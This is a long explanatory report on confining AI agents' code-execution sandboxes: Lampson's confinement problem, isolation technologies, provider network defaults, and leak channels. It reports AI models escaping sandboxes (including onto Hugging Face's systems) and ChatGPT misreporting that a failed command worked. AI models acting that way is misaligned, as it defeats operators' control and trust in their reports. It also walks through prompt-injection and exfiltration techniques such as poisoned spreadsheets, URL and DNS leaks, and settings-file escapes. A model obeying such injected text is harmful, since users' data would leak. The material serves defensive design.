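# Code sandboxes without network access: how well AI agents' code-execution tools are confined

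## What does it mean to confine a tool, and why is code execution the test case?

A code sandbox is an isolated, usually temporary machine in which an AI system runs the code it has written. AI providers and cloud companies offer sandboxes, often under the product name "code interpreter", and many of them block most or all internet access. For example, when a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a short program, which runs in the sandbox and returns the chart. With the network closed, the program should not be able to send the spreadsheet anywhere else.

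Confining a program means ensuring that it cannot pass what it receives to anyone except its caller. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and it has become pressing again because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, browsers and internal databases. Code execution is probably the easiest of a model's tools to confine, so it is a good test of whether confinement works at all.

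### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software that scans its output for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to do something such as run a program or fetch a web page. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools and reading their results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the same loop and identifies its weakness, which is that agents read untrusted data and then act on it.

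Prompt injection exploits that weak spot. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to send a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads that email along with the rest and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

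Developers cannot fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, a similar-looking flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. They fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database can never execute the data. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. David C explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection, and advises developers to limit the system's actions through safeguards that do not depend on the model.

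Measured success rates for attacks are low on some tests and high on others. According to Anthropic, an attacker using a fixed set of known attacks assembled by Gray Swan, a security-testing company, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. It had trained the attacker on the test's 40 coding scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic switched on extra detectors. The second test favors the attacker, since a real one would know the target less well and would risk detection with each retry. Still, even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attacker can send a thousand emails. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives much the same advice as David C, which is to assume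 that some manipulation will succeed and build the system so that little harm follows.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of what a system must do to confine a program. It describes two programs on a shared computer, a customer and a service. The customer gives data to the service, which belongs to somebody else, as when someone uses a tax calculator written by a stranger. Lampson assumed it was already known how to stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but the service could still do harm in two ways. It may do its job badly, in which case the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence. Or it may leak the customer's data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign.

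Lampson wanted to guarantee only that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". He accepted that a program that works when unconfined may stop working under confinement.

The paper lists ways for data to get out and sorts them into three categories.

Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious example. The service's own memory is another, if it keeps data between calls and the owner makes the next call. Other storage channels are harder to notice. For example, some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so an outside program can learn one bit from whether its attempt to open the file fails. Lampson showed that a service can send a stream of bits using three such files, one for the data and two to synchronize the sender and receiver,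 without writing anything into them.

Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to send to someone other than the customer. Lampson's example is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy, so the service can leak data by encoding it in the amount. A strict format for bills limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

A covert channel carries information through something that was never meant to carry it. For example, a service that switches between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program running at the same time can observe the pattern. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory provides encodings that get a message through reliably however faint the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

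Lampson proposed a series of rules to block these channels. The confined program must have no memory between calls. If it also calls no other program, a rule known as total isolation, it is confined. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because on a shared computer even opening a file means calling the supervisor (the operating system), and the file trick above shows how an innocent-looking call can leak information. A looser rule, transitivity, lets the program call other programs that the customer either trusts or confines in turn. The supervisor must be trusted, so somebody has to find and block every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

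Masking deals with the bill and the system load by letting the customer decide in advance everything the program will put into these channels, including the amount of the bill. Lampson conceded that this sounds absurd but pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. Enforcement for covert channels falls to the supervisor, which makes the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Because this can use a lot of resources, a customer who will accept some leakage can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

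Recent designs for agents also settle for limiting leaks rather than eliminating them. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, acknowledges that an agent could still signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, its choice between equally good phrasings, or whether it makes a request at all. The proposed remedies include sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to standard sizes, which are forms of masking and enforcement. The stated goal is to shrink and monitor these channels. A machine-checked theorem by Garby and colleagues about how information flows through an agent also leaves a gap. It is "termination-insensitive", so it does not count what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

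So nobody should expect a code sandbox to have no covert channels. How much that matters depends on the size of the data. A channel that carries a few bits per second would take a long time to leak a large spreadsheet, but it could leak a password or an access key in minutes, since these may be only a few hundred bits long.

### Who is who when an agent runs code

Most of Lampson's roles are easy to assign here. The customer is the user who uploaded the spreadsheet. The service is the program the model wrote and any software packages it loads. The supervisor is the software that runs the sandbox and the provider's machines around it, and the user has little choice but to trust both.

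It is harder to identify a counterpart to the service's owner. In 1973 the owner had written the service and might want the data. A program that a model wrote ten seconds ago has no owner in that sense, and normally nobody outside is waiting to receive the data, so an adversary has to come from somewhere else.

The danger may come from a prompt injection hidden in a stranger's document. The user uploads the document, and the model writes code that tries to send the user's other files away. The danger may also come from a bad package. This case is closest to Lampson's, because an outsider wrote the code and may have written it to steal data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own designs and failures, points out that any outside resource brings both dangers, because it may contain code that runs and text that the model reads. Checking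 versions, signatures and source code helps protect against malicious code but not against instructions hidden in the text.

The model itself may also be the adversary, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. More serious cases came to light in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from within a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems. These were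 tests of hacking ability, and a model that is drawing a sales chart has far less reason to try to escape. But the incidents show that a model can't be assumed to always act in the customer's interest.

Confinement is attractive because it should work equally well against all of these. If there is no way out, it doesn't matter why the code tried to leave. Anthropic makes this point about credentials, saying that if they never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether a user, a model or an attacker is at fault. Training and filters offer weaker protection because they affect only what a model tends to do.

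Users can also be adversaries, in which case the provider is the one at risk. With the code tool in its claude.ai chat product, Anthropic was mainly protecting its own infrastructure, and its customers from one another. A user who reached another customer's files would break confinement, but one who gets the sandbox to list its own system files does not, because the output goes to that user.

Confining a tool does not confine the agent that uses it. Lampson's scheme allows a confined program to pass everything to its caller, and the sandbox's immediate caller is the agent, acting for the user. If the agent can also send email, it can mail out a result that properly left the sandbox, and no sandbox can prevent this.

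### Why code execution is the favourable case

In OpenAI's analysis, an attack on an agent needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. An email tool inherently has both, since anyone can write to the inbox and the agent can send information to other people. Web search also has both, since strangers write the pages it returns and the wording of a query can carry data to an outside company.

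In Lampson's terms, the email and the search query are legitimate channels, and nobody can close them without losing the tool. Masking them would require the user to decide every word in advance, which would amount to writing the email themselves. Providers can instead check what is being sent. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This is useful, but it depends on detecting the right cases.

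Code execution needs no such outside party, because it only turns code and files into text and files. A program can sort a table, fit a curve, convert a document or run software tests without contacting anyone. Total isolation, which Lampson thought impractical, is feasible here, partly because a provider can now put an operating system inside the sandbox with the program, so that far fewer of the program's calls reach anything shared. The source remains, since an uploaded file can still hide instructions, but without network access the code that those instructions produce has no obvious place to send anything.

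Isolating a code tool limits what it can do. The claude.ai code tool runs on Anthropic's servers with a file system that lasts for one session. Anthropic says the possible damage is minimal "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". Programmers are used to downloading packages and querying live data, and each of those requires some exception to the isolation.

If providers cannot confine a code-execution tool, which has no need of the outside world, they are therefore unlikely to be able to confine email or search. But success with code execution would not show that anyone could confine a tool whose whole purpose is to communicate.

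### Leaks, escapes and two tests

Sandboxes fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a leak, data leaves the sandbox while the code stays inside. In an escape, the code gains control of something outside.

Anthropic describes a leak from Claude Cowork, a desktop product that works on a folder the user selects. A malicious file in that folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules rightly allowed the upload address because the product needs it to function. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." In contrast, the break-out that led to Hugging Face's systems was an escape. A milder escape occurred during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, when the model exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its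 environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

Escapes and leaks usually need different repairs. An escape generally exploits a bug in the isolating software, and users lose nothing when developers patch it. A leak often runs through an opening that the designers left on purpose, so closing it may remove something people were using. An escape often makes a leak possible, but a leak can also happen without one. Lampson's paper is about leaks and treats the problem of running untrusted programs safely as already solved well enough, which the incidents of 2026 make harder to accept.

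Any code sandbox should therefore be tested on whether data and code stay where the provider said they would, and on whether the tool is still useful when confined. The second test is necessary because a machine that accepts no files and returns no answers would fully satisfy Lampson's definition. It also catches a more likely failure, in which a provider ships a sandbox with the network off and users turn the network back on because they can't get their work done.

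## How does a hosted code sandbox work, and how do files get in and out?

Suppose someone in a payroll office uploads a spreadsheet of salaries to a chat assistant and asks for a chart of average pay by department. The user doesn't know that someone who edited the spreadsheet earlier added an instruction in a column nobody looks at, telling any AI reading the file to send the names and salaries to an outside web address.

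### From upload to chart

Files go to the provider's storage before they reach the sandbox. A developer building on Anthropic's models uploads a file, receives an identifier and includes that identifier in the request, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool*. The service then copies the file into the sandbox. OpenAI's equivalent automatically puts any file included in the request into the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*.

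Next the model decides whether to run code. Claude answers simple arithmetic directly but writes a program for data analysis or charts. If no sandbox is running, the service starts one of a fixed size. Anthropic's has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, while OpenAI lets developers choose between 1 and 64 GB of memory. Anthropic preinstalls the common Python libraries for tables and charts, so programs that use them can start without downloading anything.

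The model's first program usually prints the column names and a few rows, because the model needs to know how the file is laid out. This is often the point at which the hidden instruction reaches the model. Until then it was just data on a disk, and Python does not obey sentences written in English. Once a program prints that row, the text goes back to the model with the rest of the output, and the model may mistake it for a request. (Some products also give the model the text of an uploaded file directly, in which case the instruction arrives sooner.)

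*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes how ChatGPT's sandbox runs code. A small web server in the sandbox receives code from OpenAI's servers. It passes the code to a Jupyter kernel, a program that runs Python in pieces and keeps the variables between them, and then sends back the results. Uploaded and generated files are stored in the same folder.

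The model writes a second program, which averages the salaries and draws the chart. The service returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, a number indicating success or failure, and the chart as a file. If something went wrong, the model can correct the program and run it again. Otherwise it writes its answer, and the user sees a paragraph and an image.

If the model follows the hidden instruction, it also writes a program that tries to connect to the attacker's address and send the salary table. Without network access, the connection fails, the table is not sent, and the model gets an error message.

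But the sandbox may be only one of the model's tools. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user complained mainly about the time ChatGPT wasted by repeatedly trying to fetch web pages from inside its offline sandbox. Each attempt failed, and ChatGPT then used its separate web search tool, which worked. Once, it told the user that it had retrieved a document with the command that had failed. For the payroll office, it matters more that the model can try another tool after its program is blocked, and that its account of what it did may be wrong.

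The hidden instruction could also be one that needs no network, such as to leave one department out of the chart. Confinement doesn't prevent this, so the user has to catch it by checking the result.

### What keeps the code inside the machine

The provider can't know in advance what code the model will write, so it has to assume the code is hostile. It also runs many customers' programs on the same physical computer. The most important thing to protect on that computer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and network connections for every program. A program makes a system call to have the kernel do something, such as open a file. If a system call triggers a bug in the kernel, the program may be able to take over the whole computer, including other customers' sandboxes.

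An ordinary container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system and hides the other programs on the machine. This stops code from reading a neighbour's files. But containers share the host's kernel, so "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them", according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines. Operators can reduce the danger by blocking system calls that a program doesn't need. This works well for a web server that does the same job all day, but badly for a code interpreter, which has to run whatever code the model writes. gVisor's introduction for security researchers notes that a filter meant to suit most programs ends up exposing most of the kernel.

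gVisor, which Anthropic uses for code execution in claude.ai, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. Its developers rewrote the Linux system-call interface in Go, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. When a program asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in a table that it keeps for that sandbox and returns the answer without involving the host's kernel. Some requests do need the host, and for those gVisor makes a limited set of calls of its own, under a strict filter. It never forwards the program's call. To break out, according to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which have no code in common.

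*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on shared servers, notes that gVisor slows down programs that make a lot of system calls. Programs can also use only the Linux features that gVisor's developers have rewritten. gVisor doesn't prevent attacks on the processor itself, in which one program infers another's data from side effects of how the chip works. These attacks are closely related to Lampson's covert channels, and virtual machines are exposed to them too.

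A microVM gives each sandbox its own complete kernel, running on a simulated computer that the processor's virtualization hardware keeps separate from the host. Code that takes over this kernel controls only its own sandbox. To reach the host, it still has to find a bug in the software that simulates the computer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its version of that software, Firecracker, as small as it could. A Firecracker machine has a network card, a disk and a keyboard whose only key resets the machine. Leaving out other devices removes code that might contain bugs. It also shortens startup, which AWS measured at under 125 milliseconds on one of its servers, fast enough to give every job its own machine.

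AWS's code interpreter runs on Firecracker, according to Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*. The commercial services E2B and Vercel Sandbox also run on Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers.

The gVisor project calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation" but objects that each one reserves memory and boots a full kernel. *SideKernel* relies on microVMs but cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as on the theory. Anthropic's experience supports that caution. It reported that gVisor and the virtual machine software had proved dependable in its products, and that a network proxy it had written itself failed in its most consequential incident. A customer choosing a sandbox should probably worry less about whether it uses gVisor or a microVM such as Firecracker, and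 more about the newer software the provider has built around them.

Python can also run without a Linux system around it. Developers have compiled the Python interpreter into WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that web browsers and some other programs can execute. Code in this form can read and write only one block of memory, so it cannot inspect the memory of the program running it. It can reach files or other resources only through functions that program provides. This design leaves the code very little to attack, but the software that executes WebAssembly can still have bugs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents that handle financial transactions, therefore goes too far in describing the result as "bulletproof isolation".

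ChatGPT's Canvas, an editor for documents and code, runs Python this way in the user's browser, according to Park. Code that escaped the sandbox would therefore end up in the browser on the user's computer, not on a server that OpenAI shares among customers. That might be worse for the payroll office, though it would be less of a risk to OpenAI.

### Closing the network is a separate decision

None of these layers determines whether a program can contact the internet. One of the three devices in a Firecracker machine is a network card. gVisor includes a complete set of network software, and the operator decides whether to connect it to anything. OpenAI's developer settings for a container have separate fields for the memory limit and the network policy, which can include an allowlist.

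So a sandbox can have excellent isolation and an open network. E2B, for example, runs on Firecracker but leaves internet access on by default. If the model in the payroll example obeyed the hidden instruction, its program would connect to the attacker's address and send the salaries, even though Firecracker was working as designed. An ordinary container with no network connection would stop that program, but it would protect much less well against an attacker who knew of a bug in the shared kernel.

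Isolation mainly prevents escapes, and network rules mainly prevent leaks. The word "sandbox" on a product page may refer to either, so a buyer has to ask about both.

It also matters where the provider enforces the network rules, because code that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox can change any rules set there. Anthropic built six main isolation mechanisms into the virtual machine for Claude Cowork and enforces two of them from outside the machine's kernel, so those two would hold even if the agent took full control inside. *Tracekit Box* goes further and gives the microVM only the communication channels that the host offers.

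### Uploads, mounted folders and downloads

With the network closed, files are the main thing that crosses the sandbox's boundary, and the simplest way to get them in is to copy them. The payroll spreadsheet in the sandbox is a duplicate, so a program that ruins it does not damage the original. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, written when the service was still in preview, gives a limit of 100 MB for files sent with a request and 5 GB for files transferred through S3, Amazon's storage service, using terminal commands. To use the larger limit, however, the sandbox needs a connection to S3.

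A desktop agent can instead mount a folder, which makes a folder on the user's computer appear inside the sandbox. Nothing has to be copied, and changes take effect on the user's disk immediately. Claude Cowork offers three settings: the agent may only read the files, may read and change them, or may read and change but not delete them. Anthropic warns that a symbolic link in the folder, which points to something elsewhere on the disk, can let the agent reach files the user never shared. This happens if the software checks the link's own location and then follows it. The software has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

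Anthropic's developer service gives each command a new, empty output folder. When the command finishes, the service collects the files at the top level of that folder and returns their identifiers. Everything else stays in the sandbox. OpenAI's service includes references to generated files in the model's next message, and the developer's software downloads them. Both services return files to whoever made the request, as Lampson's definition allows. Neither service's documentation mentions checking the files for dangerous contents.

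Anthropic attaches a signed record to images, audio and video that customers download through its developer service. A chart saved as a PNG would carry a statement that Claude provided the file, with a time but no information about the user. The company doesn't sign PDFs or office documents, and a screenshot of a signed image doesn't carry the record. The signature helps trace where an image came from but doesn't show whether a file is safe.

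### What survives between sessions

Temporary machines vary widely in how long they last. OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use and cannot recover it. AWS's code interpreter runs for 15 minutes by default and can run for up to eight hours. Anthropic's developer service starts a new container for each request, but a developer can send an earlier container's identifier to continue with the same files. The service saves an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days after the container was created.

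This persistence lets users return to an analysis without uploading everything again. It also gives the sandbox the memory between calls that Lampson's first rule would forbid. Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction in the salary spreadsheet and leaves a file behind. If the developer resumes the same container the following week to work on bonuses, the file will still be there alongside the new data.

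*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a sandbox reused across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. AWS's service for running whole agents gives each session its own microVM, then shuts the machine down and clears its memory when the session ends, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. But keeping sandboxes around is getting cheaper. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises saving idle sandboxes automatically and resuming them within milliseconds, so customers don't pay for memory while a sandbox is idle.

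In 2023, OpenAI gave each user of the early ChatGPT code interpreter a single sandbox, so two conversations open at the same time could share a disk. A user who tested this saved a file in one conversation and found it in another, although the model's replies had described the sessions as separate. The user never saw anyone else's files. The response from OpenAI was that the overlap was surprising but harmless, since both conversations belonged to one person. That reasoning assumes that only users give instructions. Through prompt injection, a malicious document opened in one conversation might have gained access to files that the user had uploaded in another.

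A temporary sandbox can still last long enough for an attack to do harm. Park showed that a hidden instruction could lead ChatGPT to start a background program in its sandbox. The program then altered the links in documents that the user uploaded later in the same session. It stopped when the session ended, but a session could last several hours. Blocking network access would not have prevented this, because the altered documents left the sandbox through the user's normal downloads. Park recommended disabling background programs or restricting what they can do.

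### Fetching a file from the web

Users often want to analyse a file that is on the web. In January 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that ChatGPT could now do this. When asked about air quality in Los Angeles, it found a government-style table of statistics online, saved it into the sandbox and analysed it there. The sandbox still had no outgoing internet access, but the model could download the file with a separate tool named container.download, as Willison (2026) explained in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*.

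The model gives the tool a web address and a place to save the file. Software with internet access then fetches the file and writes it into the sandbox, so the model's Python program never makes a connection. Willison had ChatGPT download a file from a server whose logs he could read, and saw that the request came from a Microsoft data centre in Iowa. In the same update, OpenAI also let the sandbox install software packages through an internal server, again without opening the network to the program.

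Every download also sends data out, because the request includes an address. An address can have extra text at the end, and a web server records the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker persuades the model to add an employee's salary to an address on the attacker's server and then fetch that address, the attacker can read the salary in the server's records, whether or not the server returns a file. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this danger and notes that it also applies to embedded images, which a chat program may load without the user clicking on anything.

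Researchers had known about the problem for years. A security researcher from Embrace The Red reported a leak of this type to OpenAI in early 2023 but met with little interest in fixing it (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, restricted image loading in May 2023.

The container.download tool guards against this kind of leak by refusing any address that has not already appeared in the conversation. When Willison asked ChatGPT to make up an address with extra text and download it, the tool returned an error with an instruction to open the address with the web browsing tool first. An attacker has to write an address into the spreadsheet before the model reads the salaries, so that address can't contain them. The tool rejects any address with the salaries added because it is new to the conversation.

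Since the error message directs the model to the browsing tool, the protection is only as good as that tool's rules. Willison got a short made-up address past those rules, but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier parts of the conversation. He thought the design was probably safe but wondered how it would hold up against an experienced attacker.

Two days later, OpenAI described a stricter rule for web content that ChatGPT retrieves automatically. An independent crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds a list of addresses that are already public. The agent may load an address on the list; otherwise, it has to look for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI had found a list of trusted websites inadequate, partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. The company acknowledged that its rule only prevents data from leaking through the address,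 and that the page or file retrieved may still contain harmful instructions.

Anthropic's equivalent for Claude accepts addresses that the user typed or that a web search returned. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not fetch an address that it composed itself or that code in the sandbox produced. Without the second restriction, a program could put the salaries into an address and pass it to the model to open. The tool originally also accepted links found on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had used chains of these links on a specially built website to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and that Anthropic had since stopped the tool from following them.

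The weakness there was that choosing among existing addresses can itself convey information, even if nothing is hidden in any of them. Rules about known addresses make it very hard to send out a whole spreadsheet, but they can't stop every small leak of this kind.

### Dangerous files coming in

Hidden instructions are the main danger in the payroll spreadsheet, but a file can also disrupt the software that opens it. In June 2024 Park uploaded an Excel file containing a hyperlink that made the software in ChatGPT's sandbox fail. The sandbox's web server did not handle the error properly, and the user saw only a general error message. The flaw was gone by December 2024. Park argued that attackers could exploit similar weaknesses to crash services or insert malicious code. The test produced only the failure, so it is better evidence of careless error handling than of a way to steal data.

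Some file formats can run code when a program loads them. One is pickle, which Python programmers use to save data and which OpenAI's code interpreter accepts. This adds little risk in a hosted sandbox, because the sandbox is designed to run unchecked code and restricts code from a pickle file in the same way as code from the model.

Untrusted files matter more on a user's own computer than in a hosted sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works on folders that developers often download from strangers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports about it, three of which concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded folder could include a settings file with a command that Claude Code would run while starting up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making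 Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading a project's settings.

### Dangerous files going out

A file that leaves the sandbox can do harm later if a program outside acts on it. In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, reported seven such problems and related ones in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*). These four coding agents work on a developer's own computer, where a sandbox is supposed to keep the agent's actions within a project folder.

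The agent is allowed to write in that folder because its job is to write code. But other programs on the computer, which run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, also read the folder. An editor may check it for settings that specify which program to start, and version-control software, which records changes to the code, may check it for commands to run. In four of the seven cases, the agent wrote or changed a file of this kind, and a trusted program then ran what the agent had put in it. This didn't require the sandbox software to malfunction, and a hidden instruction in a downloaded project could be enough to trigger it.

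In one of the other three cases, the sandbox allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete. In another, an agent could run certain "safe" commands without asking, but the software checked only the command's name and not its options, some of which made it do more than read. The third case affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, which could reach a container-management service on the same computer. That service has broad access to the machine, and agents could use it to do things they were not allowed to do directly.

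Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws specific to their products, and Cohen and colleagues list the container service problem as fixed too. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that an attacker would first have to deceive the user, for example into trusting a malicious project. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Its reasoning seems weak, since opening a stranger's project is a normal part of a developer's work.

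Cohen and colleagues sensibly recommend treating settings that can start programs as sensitive, asking the user before an agent changes them, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. But they go too far in concluding that an agent was never sandboxed if it can write files that other systems will later act on. Any useful sandbox returns something, so none would qualify by this standard.

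A hosted sandbox has an advantage here because someone normally has to download its files, and no editor monitors the folder. How much this helps depends on what the user asked for. The payroll office can display a chart saved as an image with little risk. But if it asked for a script to redraw the chart every month, someone will run that script on an office computer that can access the network and the rest of the payroll files.

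## Which services shut off the network by default?

The program that tried to send the salaries away failed because its sandbox had no network connection. Some services would not have stopped it, because they leave the network on by default. Others keep it off unless the customer asks for it. Anthropic does both, depending on the product and the plan.

In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the Python environment can't make outside web requests, so users have to upload any data they need or connect a source, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. The containers OpenAI runs for developers who use its models through its API also have no outgoing network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Shell*.

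Microsoft blocks outgoing traffic by default in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which give developers sandboxes from a pool. Google's sandbox for agents has "no network access", according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*. Anthropic blocks all network access for code that developers run through the Claude API. In its chat product, claude.ai, individual users get a connection limited to approved sites, while new Enterprise customers get no connection, according to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*.

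E2B and Vercel, which sell sandboxes to developers, give each sandbox full internet access unless the developer restricts it. AWS offers three network modes for its AgentCore code interpreter. Public mode allows internet access, VPC mode connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer runs within AWS, and Sandbox mode restricts network access.

| Service (date of documentation) | Default | Who can change it, and to what | What still works when the network is off |
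|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Chat (August 2026) | Off | Only OpenAI | Web search and connected file sources |
| OpenAI: API containers (May 2026) | Off | An administrator approves sites, then a developer requests them | File transfers through the API |
| Anthropic: claude.ai Free, Pro, Max and Ultra (November 2026) | On, for approved sites | The user: on or off | Connected services |
| Anthropic: claude.ai Team (November 2026) | Unclear: Anthropic gives two answers | The organisation's owner: four settings, from off to almost fully open | Connected services |
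| Anthropic: claude.ai Enterprise (November 2026) | Off for new customers | The organisation's owner: the same four settings | Connected services |
| Anthropic: Claude API (September 2026) | Off | Only Anthropic | File transfers and the developer's own tools |
| Google Cloud: Code Execution | Off | — | The developer's calls to the sandbox |
| Microsoft: Azure dynamic sessions (May 2026) | Off | The developer, when creating the pool: on or off | The developer's calls to the sandbox |
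| AWS: AgentCore code interpreter | Depends on the mode | The customer: Public, Sandbox or VPC | Name lookups, in Sandbox mode |
| E2B (November 2026) | On | The developer, at any time: on, off, or lists of addresses | The developer's commands and file transfers, and incoming visits |
| Vercel: Sandbox (March 2026) | On | The developer, at any time: three modes | No outgoing traffic, not even name lookups |

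Google's Gemini API has a separate tool with almost the same name as the Google Cloud sandbox. Developers can't add Python libraries to the fixed set in the Gemini tool, according to Google Cloud's *Code execution*. This rules out package downloads, but not necessarily other connections, because Python can contact a website without extra libraries. A developer with confidential data should first test whether the tool can reach the network.

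Anthropic says both that the network is off by default on Team plans and that it is on by default for package managers, the programs that download and install software. The owner of a Team account therefore needs to check the setting.

Defaults can also change with little notice. In January 2026, Willison could find no documentation for the package installs that ChatGPT allowed. Willison (2026) reported in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that the installs had stopped working by late August, and complained about OpenAI's changelogs.

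### What "off" still permits

Switching off the network leaves the agent's other tools and connections working. In ChatGPT, for example, users can still attach files from Google Drive, OneDrive or SharePoint.

Anthropic tells organisations that turning off network access in claude.ai eliminates "entirely" the risk that an attacker tricks Claude into sending data to outside servers. But it adds in a note that connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI assistants to outside services, keep working whatever the network setting. If a payroll office has connected Claude to its messaging service, for example, Claude can still put salaries in a message. Anthropic advises organisations to evaluate these connections separately, but an owner who reads only the main claim could easily miss that.

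The code execution tool in the Claude API has no setting for turning on network access, so a developer can't open the sandbox even to download one package. But according to Anthropic, in newer versions of the tool, a program running in the sandbox can call other tools that the developer has supplied. If the developer lets it call a tool that sends email, the program can send an email without a network connection. This isn't a flaw in the sandbox, because the developer has chosen to allow it, but a developer who relies on the sandbox being closed needs to check what each of those tools can do.

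Text from strangers can also enter the closed sandbox, because Claude's current web search tool filters its results there before the model reads them. Anthropic starts a sandbox automatically for this. Some developers also let Claude run commands on their own machines, with whatever network access those machines have. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses the two environments, so a program that the developer expected to run in the closed sandbox might run on the developer's machine instead.

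OpenAI's API containers block outbound traffic until an administrator lists the sites the organisation permits and a developer names the ones a particular request needs. A request fails if it names a site that isn't on the administrator's list. This protects the organisation from a careless developer, as long as the administrator has chosen the list carefully.

Microsoft's customers turn the network on or off when they create a pool of sandboxes, and one pool can run up to 600 sandboxes at once. A developer who needs the network for one task should probably create a separate pool for that task.

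Vercel lets developers change the network setting while a sandbox is running. It suggests starting with the network on, downloading whatever the job needs, and turning the network off before running code that nobody has checked. This is a sensible compromise, since the code has its packages but can't send anything out. But if the payroll spreadsheet is already in the sandbox during the download stage, a malicious package could send it out before the developer turns the network off.

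### Do name lookups still work?

To contact a website by name, a program first has to look up the site's numerical address. It sends the name to a name server, which may forward it to a server run by the name's owner. The program can put data in the name, so a sandbox that allows these lookups can leak data even if it blocks all other traffic. Researchers got data out of AWS's Sandbox mode this way.

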